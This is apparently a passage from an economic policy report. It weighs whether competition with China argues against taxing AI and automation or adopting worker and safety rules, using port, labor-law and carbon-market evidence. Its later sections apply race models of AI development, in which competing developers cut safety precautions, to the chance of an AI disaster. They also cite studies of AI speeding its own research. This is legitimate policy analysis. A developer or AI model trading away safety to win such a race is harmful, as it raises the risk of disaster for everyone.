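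In October 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on AI and jobs. It told officials to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to manage its scope and pace in labor-intensive industries, as Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports. Officials who review AI projects in sectors that need market-access approval must also assess the risk to jobs if it could be large. But the State Council only encourages companies to warn affected workers in advance, and the guidelines contain no penalties and do not limit how many jobs a company may automate.

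### China's subsidies for the same machines

China spends heavily to speed up automation. Its central bank lends to commercial banks at 1.25% so that they can finance technology and new equipment. The program grew from 500 billion yuan in April 2024 to 1.2 trillion in January 2026, according to Caixin's *China Expands Loan Support for Tech Innovations and Equipment Upgrades* (2026). It now covers 14 sectors, including AI, as Jiemian's *China expands tech upgrade relending program to 1.2 trillion yuan* reports. Special treasury bonds provide a further 200 billion yuan for equipment, according to INP-WealthPK's *China allocates 200 billion yuan in 2026 for manufacturing equipment upgrades* (2026).

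Some of the support is specifically for robots. Shanghai offers up to 10 million yuan for using AI-driven robots in factories (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing*, 2026). Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 10)* (2026) reports that national ministries also told local governments and state-owned companies to test such robots, and set a goal of more than 10,000 humanoid robots in commercial use by the end of 2026.

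Either the subsidies or the dismissal rules can matter more to a firm, depending on whether it is growing. Suppose a factory borrows 5 million yuan for a machine that does the work of ten people, each earning 100,000 yuan a year. The government pays 1.5 percentage points of the interest for up to two years, which is worth 150,000 yuan, or 3% of the price. If the factory is growing and buys the machine instead of hiring, it keeps the whole subsidy.

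If the factory dismisses ten people who have each worked there for ten years, ordinary severance of one month's pay per year of service comes to about 830,000 yuan. If the dismissals are unlawful, it usually has to pay twice that, or a third of the price of the machine. For this factory, the law discourages automation much more than the subsidy encourages it.

China's rules on dismissing permanent employees are stricter than those of nearly every OECD member, according to the OECD's index, yet Chinese factories installed 59% of the world's new robots in 2025. Strict laws have not stopped rapid automation there, possibly because so many factories were expanding and because local officials do not always enforce the law.

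### An AI tax in China

In June 2026, Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, said that governments should build stronger safety nets rather than simply invest more in AI. She suggested an "AI substitution tax" as one possible source of support, according to Caixin's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026). Trivium China's *Policy advisors advocate for taxing AI* (2026) describes her as one of several prominent economists who want to tax AI to pay for the disruption it causes.

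The government has not taken up the idea, and the October guidelines do not mention a tax. In November, Li Xuhong, a tax scholar at the Beijing National Accounting Institute, argued in Eastmoney's *AI时代税制怎么改？* (2026) that taxes on robots or computing power would be hard to define and would make innovation more expensive. She would rather improve the taxation of dividends and share sales, and apply a value-added tax to AI services that businesses can deduct. Korinek and Lockwood recommend a similar approach for countries in general.

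So a country considering a robot tax can't count on China to match it. But China isn't leaving employers free to replace people either.

### Hyundai's humanoid robots

In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group announced that Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, would start work at its car plant in Georgia in 2028. The group also plans to have the capacity to build 30,000 robots a year by then. Hyundai's South Korean union replied that no robot would enter its workplaces without an agreement between the union and management.

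The union pointed out that keeping one position staffed around the clock takes three workers, who cost about 300 million won a year (roughly $200,000), while a robot needs only maintenance after purchase. Suppose a robot costs 200 million won and can replace just one of the three workers. It would pay for itself in about two years, and a 5% robot tax would add 10 million won to its price, delaying that point by about five weeks. The union's refusal, if it holds, would keep the robot out altogether, so a union veto can matter far more to a company than any robot tax economists have recommended.

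South Korea's Yellow Envelope Law, an amendment that took effect in March 2026, also expanded workers' right to strike to cover disputes over some management decisions that affect their working conditions. Unions might use it to strike over automation, though courts will have to decide how broadly it applies.

President Lee Jae Myung earlier proposed a tax on AI and robots, but his government has not introduced one. After the Hyundai union's statement, he compared the technology to a giant cart that nobody can avoid and said that people would have to adapt. His government wants South Korea to be among the world's top three countries in AI.

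Hyundai's dispute with its Korean union is poor evidence that resistance to robots drove investment abroad. The company was already expanding in Georgia because of American tariffs and its growing sales in the United States, and it announced that the first robots would go there before the union objected. The choice of Georgia does fit ITIF's warning that production can move to countries that automate faster, since the Korean union has no say there. Better evidence would be a Korean plant that lost a new model after its workers refused robots.

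### Contracts and bills in the United States

American limits on automation come mostly from union contracts. The strongest is the contract of the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Its members went on strike for three days in October 2024, and in February 2025 nearly 99% of those voting approved a new six-year contract. It raises wages by 62% and keeps the existing ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may introduce other new technology but must negotiate staffing with the union.

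In December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump backed the dockworkers, saying that the money automation saved was nowhere near the harm it caused American workers.

Other unions have settled for compensation. In 2023, casino workers in Las Vegas won advance notice of new technology, retraining and $2,000 per year of service for anyone who loses a job to the technology. A worker with ten years of service would receive $20,000, perhaps a third of a year's pay, so a casino that could automate the job well would still do so.

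Most American workers have no union contract, and Congress has not given them equivalent rights. The token tax and Bernie Sanders's one-time tax on AI companies are still proposals, as is a November 2025 bill from senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley that would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. The Labor Department published a framework in February 2026 for teaching workers to use AI, but it sets no new rules (Bloomberg Law, *Labor Agency Pushes Employers to Better Train Workers on AI Use*, 2026).

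States have done a little more. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that give notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI or automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 companies had ticked it. Either AI had caused few of these layoffs or companies preferred not to admit it, so a layoff tax that relied on employers to report their reasons would probably raise very little.

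California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He also vetoed two bills that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome.

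### Do automated ports work better?

Ports are a good test because automated and conventional terminals around the world do the same work, and some unions have managed to ban automation. In a conventional terminal, people drive the cranes that stack containers and the vehicles that carry them from the quay. A semi-automated terminal uses driverless stacking cranes, and a fully automated one also uses driverless vehicles.

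In 2021, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The consulting firm McKinsey had found in 2018 that automation cut a terminal's operating costs by 15% to 35% but also cut productivity by 7% to 15%. It estimated that operating costs would have to fall by about 25% to repay the extra investment. By these figures, a typical automated terminal roughly breaks even, so a country can forgo one at little cost.

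The figures may understate what automation can do now, because operators were still learning in 2018 and newer terminals may run better. A simple comparison can also mislead because ports automate for different reasons, such as high wages or a shortage of land. Machines can stack containers more densely than people can, which is worth much more in a crowded harbor than where land is cheap.

The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach have both automated and conventional terminals, because the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted automation in its 2008 contract. A 2022 study commissioned by employers found that the automated terminals handled considerably more cargo per acre. Paid hours there had risen by 31.5% since 2015, compared with 13.9% at the conventional terminals, because more cargo meant more work. A study funded by the union found that automation had eliminated the equivalent of 572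 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Both findings could be right, since a terminal can attract enough cargo to add hours while using fewer hours per container.

The World Bank ranks ports by how long ships spend in them. First place in its 2023 index went to Shanghai's Yangshan port, which has one of the world's largest automated terminals. Salalah in Oman, a conventional port, came second, and Los Angeles and Long Beach were near the bottom. Road and rail links, opening hours and ship size affect a port's rank, and may matter more than automation.

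### Did cargo leave ports that limit automation?

American East Coast ports gained cargo from the West Coast even though their labor contract banned full automation. In August 2022 New York and New Jersey together became the country's busiest container port. Importers had moved cargo east to avoid congestion in California and a possible strike, since the West Coast contract had expired that July. The wider Panama Canal, which opened in 2016, had also made it cheaper to send large ships from Asia to the East Coast.

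The East Coast might have grown even faster without the ban, so this doesn't show that the ban was harmless. But importers clearly cared more about a port's reliability than about whether it was automated, and the East Coast's own three-day strike in 2024 showed that disputes over automation can make a port less reliable.

The savings are also small compared with the cost of shipping. Suppose handling a container costs $200 at a conventional terminal, and automation saves $50, ignoring the cost of the equipment. If shipping the container from Asia to New York costs $3,000, the saving is less than 2% of that. An importer with customers in New Jersey wouldn't send the container through Canada and pay for hundreds of miles of rail or road transport to save $50.

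Ports compete harder for containers that only change ships, because each takes two crane moves, which doubles the saving, and a shipping line can choose any suitable port on its route. The United States handles few such containers, but Rotterdam and Antwerp, which are close together, compete for them and for cargo bound for Germany.

Rotterdam opened the world's first automated container terminal in 1993. Antwerp has mostly kept human drivers, and Belgian law reserves dock work there for officially recognized dockworkers. Between 2005 and 2024, container traffic rose by about 50% at Rotterdam and by about 70% at Antwerp and Zeebrugge, which merged in 2022. Antwerp owed much of its growth to the shipping line MSC, which made the port its main hub in northern Europe, and to a deeper river channel. The comparison covers only two ports, but conventional terminals and protective labor law did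 not stop Antwerp from gaining on a more automated rival.

Ports provide some evidence on productivity, but their evidence on sales in foreign markets covers only port services. The same may not hold for software or cars, because customers can buy those from anywhere and automation may save a much larger share of the price.

### Consultation rights in Europe

European workers have fewer ways to block automation than American dockworkers, but far more of them have a right to be told about it in advance. A 2002 EU directive requires employers above a certain size to inform and consult employee representatives about decisions likely to change how work is organized. Germany strengthened these rights in 2021, and employers there must discuss planned uses of AI with the works council, which can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense.

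In France, consultation rights can delay a project. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because it had started using them before it finished consulting its works council. French law normally gives the council one month to give its opinion, or two if it calls in an expert. If a tool would save €600,000 a year, waiting two months costs €100,000. A 10% token tax on a firm that spends €200,000 a year on AI would take five years to cost as much. However, the firm pays for the delay only once, and the consultation may reveal problems that would have been more expensive to fix later.

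EU law on AI gives workers a little more protection. Under the AI Act, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them, such as software that allocates tasks or evaluates performance. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027. A separate directive requires delivery and taxi platforms to explain how their software manages workers. Governments were given until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

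None of these laws prevents a European employer from eliminating a job. German courts normally accept a reorganization as a reason for dismissal if the employer follows the required steps, including considering other positions and choosing fairly among employees. In a ruling more like China's, a court in Las Palmas, Spain, held in 2019 that a company could not justify dismissing an office worker simply by showing that a software bot now did the job. That ruling came from a lower court than the one in Zhou's case and had less influence.

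### AI use and dismissal law

If strict dismissal laws kept firms from adopting AI, a smaller share of firms should use it in countries with such laws. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The table compares the share in six countries with the strictness of their dismissal laws, as measured by the OECD's index.

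| Country | Dismissal law | Firms using AI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | About average | 42% |
| Finland | Lighter than average | 38% |
| Sweden | Stricter than average | 35% |
| Belgium | Among the strictest | 35% |
| Germany | Among the strictest | 26% |
| Poland | About average | 8% |

Denmark and Poland have similarly strict dismissal laws, but AI use is five times as common in Denmark. Belgium has one of the strictest laws, but AI use there is as common as in Sweden and much more common than in Poland. Income, skills and the number of large firms seem to explain more of the differences in AI use than dismissal law does.

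The United States has the lightest dismissal law in the OECD. Its Census Bureau found that about 18% of businesses used AI at the end of 2025, which is below the EU's figure. But the Census Bureau includes the smallest firms and asks only about the previous two weeks, so the American rate would probably be higher under Eurostat's definition. China's figure of more than 30% covers only manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

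These are only correlations. A firm that uses one chatbot to draft emails counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI, though the dismissal laws in the table would affect the second firm much more. AI use is also not one of the four meanings of competitiveness. It shows at most whether adoption has slowed, which is the first step in the argument from rivalry.

Few studies directly evaluate AI rules that protect workers. Most of the rules are too new, and China's guidelines and rulings took effect across the country or a whole region while subsidies were also growing, which makes their effects hard to isolate. The firm-size thresholds in European and American law probably offer the best way to measure such effects. New York's notice rule applies to employers with 50 or more full-time workers in the state, and many European countries require worker consultation only above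 a similar size. Economists could compare AI use, investment and exports at firms just above and below these thresholds, much as Kang, Lee and Quach did with the sales thresholds in the Korean tax credit.

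## Does the argument from rivalry apply equally to distributive and safety rules?

Opponents of safety regulation also warn that China will win if other countries hold back. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against such rules by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". But a rival's choices affect a token tax and a rule against dangerous models differently, mainly because most of the tax's benefits go to people at home, while a rule that prevents an AI disaster benefits people everywhere, including in countries that did nothing to prevent it.

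### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model of a race to build powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

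A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives

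s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

When two teams race and both the importance of skill (μ) and the hostility between teams (e) equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams are less hostile, with e = 0.5, they choose complete safety. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because a team gains less by skimping on safety when skill matters more.

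If one of the two hostile teams adopts complete safety while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%. The chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the less careful team now usually wins. A country that imposes a strict safety rule on its own developers could likewise lose most of its chance of winning while barely reducing the danger.

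*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that, in its model, the size of a potential disaster does not deter players from racing, though many people expect it would. The disaster hits every player, whoever causes it, so its size cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy first, leaving only the fear of coming second. But this reasoning fails for a player who expects the rival to be safer than itself, since letting the rival win would then reduce the danger.

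*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that it is in a country's interest to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Supporters of racing think each country does best by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing also raises the risks to the country that races, and makes its opponent more likely to race. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this second effect because it assumes each team takes the others' choices as given.

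### Two countries and one rule

A simpler game compares taxes and safety rules. Suppose a country that adopts a rule loses 3. Its rival gains 2 of that, in orders and factories that move there, and no one gains the other 1. The table shows one country's result compared with a world in which neither adopts the rule.

| Benefit of each country's rule | It adopts alone | Only the rival adopts | Both adopt |
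|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at home | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| 2 at home and 2 abroad | −1 | +4 | +3 |
| 2 at home | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A tax with a domestic benefit of 4 is worth adopting whatever the rival does. The country gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival does nothing, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival also adopts the tax.

A safety rule that brings 2 to each country has the same total benefit, but a country that adopts it alone loses 1. If the rival has already adopted it, adopting it too reduces the country's payoff from 4 to 3. So neither country adopts it, and each gets 0 instead of the 3 it would get if both did.

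A tax with a domestic benefit of only 2 has the same problem. Neither country adopts it alone, though both would gain 1 by adopting it together. So a distributive rule can need international agreement as much as a safety rule does, if its benefits are modest compared with its cost.

In this game, adopting a rule changes a country's own result by the home benefit minus the cost, whatever its rival does. With these numbers, a tax is stuck if its home benefit is between 1 and 3, meaning that neither country gains by adopting it but both would gain if both did. Below 1, the tax isn't worth having even if both countries adopt it. A safety rule that brings the same benefit to both countries is stuck over a wider range, from 0.5 to 3.

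The trap exists for the tax only because the rival gains from it. If the 3 were simply lost instead of going to the rival, a tax worth adopting together would also be worth adopting alone. The trap would remain for the safety rule, because each country would prefer to let the other pay for it.

How much rivals gain depends on whether they are competing for real income or for factories. In Leone's model and in Tyers and Zhou's, real incomes elsewhere did not rise when one region taxed robots or held back from automating. But Keen and colleagues' estimates suggest that much of the investment one country loses reappears in another, so rivals may still gain factories.

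A government may also care only about staying ahead. If it alone adopts the first tax in the table, it gains 1 and its rival gains 2, so it falls behind by 1. It would therefore reject the tax even though the tax makes its own people better off. This is why arguments about "leadership" count against many more rules than arguments about prosperity do.

Some safety rules don't belong in the second row. Crash standards for self-driving cars protect people on the country's own roads and apply to imported cars too, so a country can adopt them without waiting for other countries to do the same.

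Sharing gains across borders can also affect safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model to include a promise by developers to give away much of any enormous profit they make from AI. If the winner of the race between the two hostile teams had to give the loser a quarter of its gains, losing would hurt less, each team would choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 25%. If they split the gains equally, neither would have a reason to cut corners on safety. An ordinary national tax does not have this effect, because the money stays in the winner's country.

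### Why rivalry may matter less for taxes

A rival cannot cancel the benefit of most distributive rules. If Belgium taxes AI and spends the money on retraining, Belgian workers get the retraining whatever China does. If Belgium instead makes its few AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, Belgians are still exposed to a disaster that starts in China.

The losses from a tax also tend to come slowly and are often reversible. An exporter that loses 1% of its orders this year can win them back once the government lowers the rate. South Korea cut its investment credits in 2018 and was expanding them again within a few years. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI permanently decides the outcome, so a developer that loses the race has no second attempt, though AI may not develop that way.

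A tax also raises money to compensate the people it hurts. If a token tax raises $1 billion and costs exporters $100 million, the government can repay them in full and still have $900 million. A safety test that delays a model by three months raises no money to repay the developer. A government can tax AI where people use it, and it can likewise ban the sale of untested models at home. Such a ban protects people from defective products but not from a disaster that starts abroad.

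Slow losses are easy to miss, though, as any small fall in exports after the Korean reform would have been. A government that changes course only after it notices the harm may keep a bad tax for a long time.

### Diffusion and national power

There is a respectable argument that rivalry matters more for taxes than for safety rules. It starts from *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a book by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, which Wellisz (2024) reviews in *Tomorrow's Electricity*. Ding argues that a country's rise depends on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies, not on dominating the newest industries, as many people assume. General-purpose technologies are those useful in nearly every industry, such as electricity.

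Britain's industrial revolution is one of Ding's examples. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he credits the slow spread of iron machinery and mechanization through the whole British economy, which the Netherlands and France did not match, rather than the rapid growth of cotton textiles, the usual explanation. A later case in his book is the United States, which overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts even though Germany led in chemicals.

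If Ding is right, a rule that affects every firm that uses AI could reduce a country's power more than a rule that slows a few developers. A token tax without a business exemption would affect all of these firms, while safety rules for the most advanced models affect perhaps a dozen companies. On this view, a government worried about its standing against China should be more relaxed about safety tests for those companies than about taxing AI use across the economy.

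If the price of AI of a given quality halves every year, a 10% tax delays the day it reaches any particular price by about seven weeks. Ding attributes success at diffusion mostly to training large numbers of ordinary engineers, so a token tax that paid for training might speed up adoption. His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions whose winners were known before he studied them, so other explanations are hard to rule out.

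His view of China complicates the argument that competition with China is a reason to oppose taxes. According to Lawfare's summary of a 2023 paper of his, China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. If that is still true, other countries have more room to tax AI use than they would if only having the best model mattered. But China has been working on this weakness, and in August 2025 its State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

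A small loss from a tax matters more if it compounds, which happens only if the tax lowers the growth rate. An economy that grows 1.9% a year instead of 2% is 2.4% smaller after 25 years, and one that grows 1.7% is about 7% smaller. If the tax instead makes the economy 0.5% smaller once and growth then continues as before, the gap is still 0.5% after 25 years. Models of robot taxes mostly describe a loss that levels off. A tax could lower growth permanently if it led firms to invent less, but those models do not include this effect.

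### How far ahead American developers are

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models range from almost nothing to eight months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The same month, Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model had led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper China Daily (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October.

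These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a gap of a few percent on a test score can take months to close. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives both measures on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best public American model scored 368. Kimi was 8% behind in score and 93 days behind in time, since an American model had first reached its score on September 1.

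The number of days also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. It will drop when the next strong Chinese model appears. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

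American developers may have better models than the ones they have released. The lag also varies by ability. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, performed well below the best models on preliminary hacking tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A lag of three to eight months seems a fair estimate for 2026, with the recent figures toward the lower end.

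### If the lead feeds on itself

A three-month lead might matter a great deal if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The best public evidence that it does comes from METR, an independent tester of AI models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and the team saw no obvious bottleneck that would keep the speed-up from continuing for another year.

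The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Readers cannot check much of the rest, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, says that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away, but lists several ways this could be wrong.

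Under these conditions, a delay need not grow until the leader is out of reach, though people often conclude that it must. If a developer's speed depends only on how good its models already are, a rival 93 days behind goes through the same stages 93 days later, and the gap stays at 93 days however fast things move. But a faster pace fits more progress into that gap, so at twice the old pace, 93 days contain as much progress as 186 days did before.

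The lag grows only if the leader has some advantage that the follower will not have 93 days later, such as customers whose payments buy more chips. It shrinks if the follower can learn from the leader's models. So far the public figures show no sign of the lag growing. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and its successor was 64 days behind in November.

The argument from rivalry against any rule therefore depends on how many days the rule delays a developer. Suppose a developer on a fixed budget would otherwise triple its computing power every year. A 5% tax on chips means it can buy about 5% fewer of them, so it reaches each level of computing power 16 days later. A safety rule that requires a month of testing before release delays it by 30 days, unless it already does the testing. With a lead of 93 days, a government could adopt both rules, but it couldn't add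 many more like them before the lead was gone.

### Taxes on developers and taxes on users

The 16 days apply to a tax on developers, such as a tax on chips or on the electricity computing centers use. This tax falls only on developers in the country that imposes it, so it directly reduces their lead over foreign developers.

In the race model, a tax that narrows the leader's lead can also make AI less safe. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader sets its level of safety at its lead divided by e, up to 1. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a tax on the leader alone cuts the lead to 0.4, its safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 60%. People who worry about AI disasters and people who worry about China therefore share a reason to dislike a tax on the leading country's developers. The model leaves out a benefit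 of such a tax, which is that slower development gives everyone more time to prepare.

A token tax on users barely changes the lead, because it also applies to what Chinese developers sell in the United States. An American developer still loses some revenue at home. If half its revenue comes from American customers and they buy 5% less, it has 2.5% less to spend on chips, which by the same calculation sets it back about eight days. The tax would also favor Chinese open-weight models somewhat, because firms can run them without paying it.

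A government cannot protect both its country's lead in advanced models and the spread of AI just by moving a tax between developers and users. Taxing users is safer if the lead decides which country is more powerful, while taxing developers is safer if Ding is right that the spread of AI decides it. Korinek and Lockwood's tax on household use, which exempts business, does little damage to either but raises less money.

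### What happened with environmental rules

Economists have tested the argument from rivalry for decades on environmental rules, which also raise costs in the country that adopts them. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed studies of trade, plant location, employment, productivity and innovation. They found that the rules cause losses in the short run, mainly in a small group of industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses are small compared with the normal fluctuations in those industries. Firms also invent more clean technology in response, but the gains from it do not cover what the rules cost them.

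Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) estimated that stricter American air-quality rules lowered total factor productivity by about 2.6% at the polluting plants that stayed open.

Europe's carbon market, which opened in 2005, is a closer match for an automation tax, because firms must hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* summarizes a study that found a 10% cut in emissions by 2012, with effects on firms' economic performance that were either positive or too small to distinguish from zero. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues later found that French manufacturers in the scheme cut emissions by 14% to 16% without any detectable loss of business.

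The EU's experience with carbon permits is encouraging for countries that want to act alone, but the policy was cautious. Permits were cheap for much of the time, and the EU gave many of them away to industries with foreign competitors. It is now phasing out the free permits and charging importers for the carbon in some goods. The European experience is a fair guide to an automation tax of a few percent with refunds for exporters, which would be similarly cautious. It is a poor guide to a tax high enough to stop automation, and no guide to a race for a lead in technology.

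Environmental policy also fits the two-country game fairly well. Soot harms mostly the people who live near it, and many governments limited it without waiting for one another. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, and carbon prices still cover only about a quarter of the world's emissions. But Europe priced carbon before its main competitors did, which the game would not have predicted. Governments sometimes pay for benefits that go mostly to foreigners, at least when the price is low.

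### Is there a race?

The argument from rivalry assumes that the United States and China are racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputed this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence of the Chinese government pursuing AGI as an urgent national project, and that American talk of a race could start one. The Transformer article draws on a later paper he co-wrote on how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race in Washington through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Companies that say America must win often use that claim to oppose regulation of themselves.

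That is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have both named AGI or something beyond it as their goal, whatever their government's priorities are. A country can also close the gap without intending to race. If Chinese developers come within three months of the frontier while their government concentrates on factories, an American government still has to consider what would happen if its own developers slowed down.

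tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think this is the question to ask, in place of how many months behind Chinese models are today. They want American companies to slow down even without a deal with China, to leave more time for work on safety. They divide Chinese capability into a part that China produces with its own chips, people and data, and a part that comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and training on the output of American models. The second part would slow down when American developers did. If half of Chinese progress depended on American models, a tax that delayed American developers by 16 days would eventually delay Chinese ones by about eight.

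Talk of a race may do more harm to safety than to redistribution. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams and μ = 1, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%, with no change in the technology. A token tax brings in the same revenue however hostile the two countries are. Hostility threatens the tax only if it leads a government to judge policy solely by who is ahead and ignore what its own people gain.
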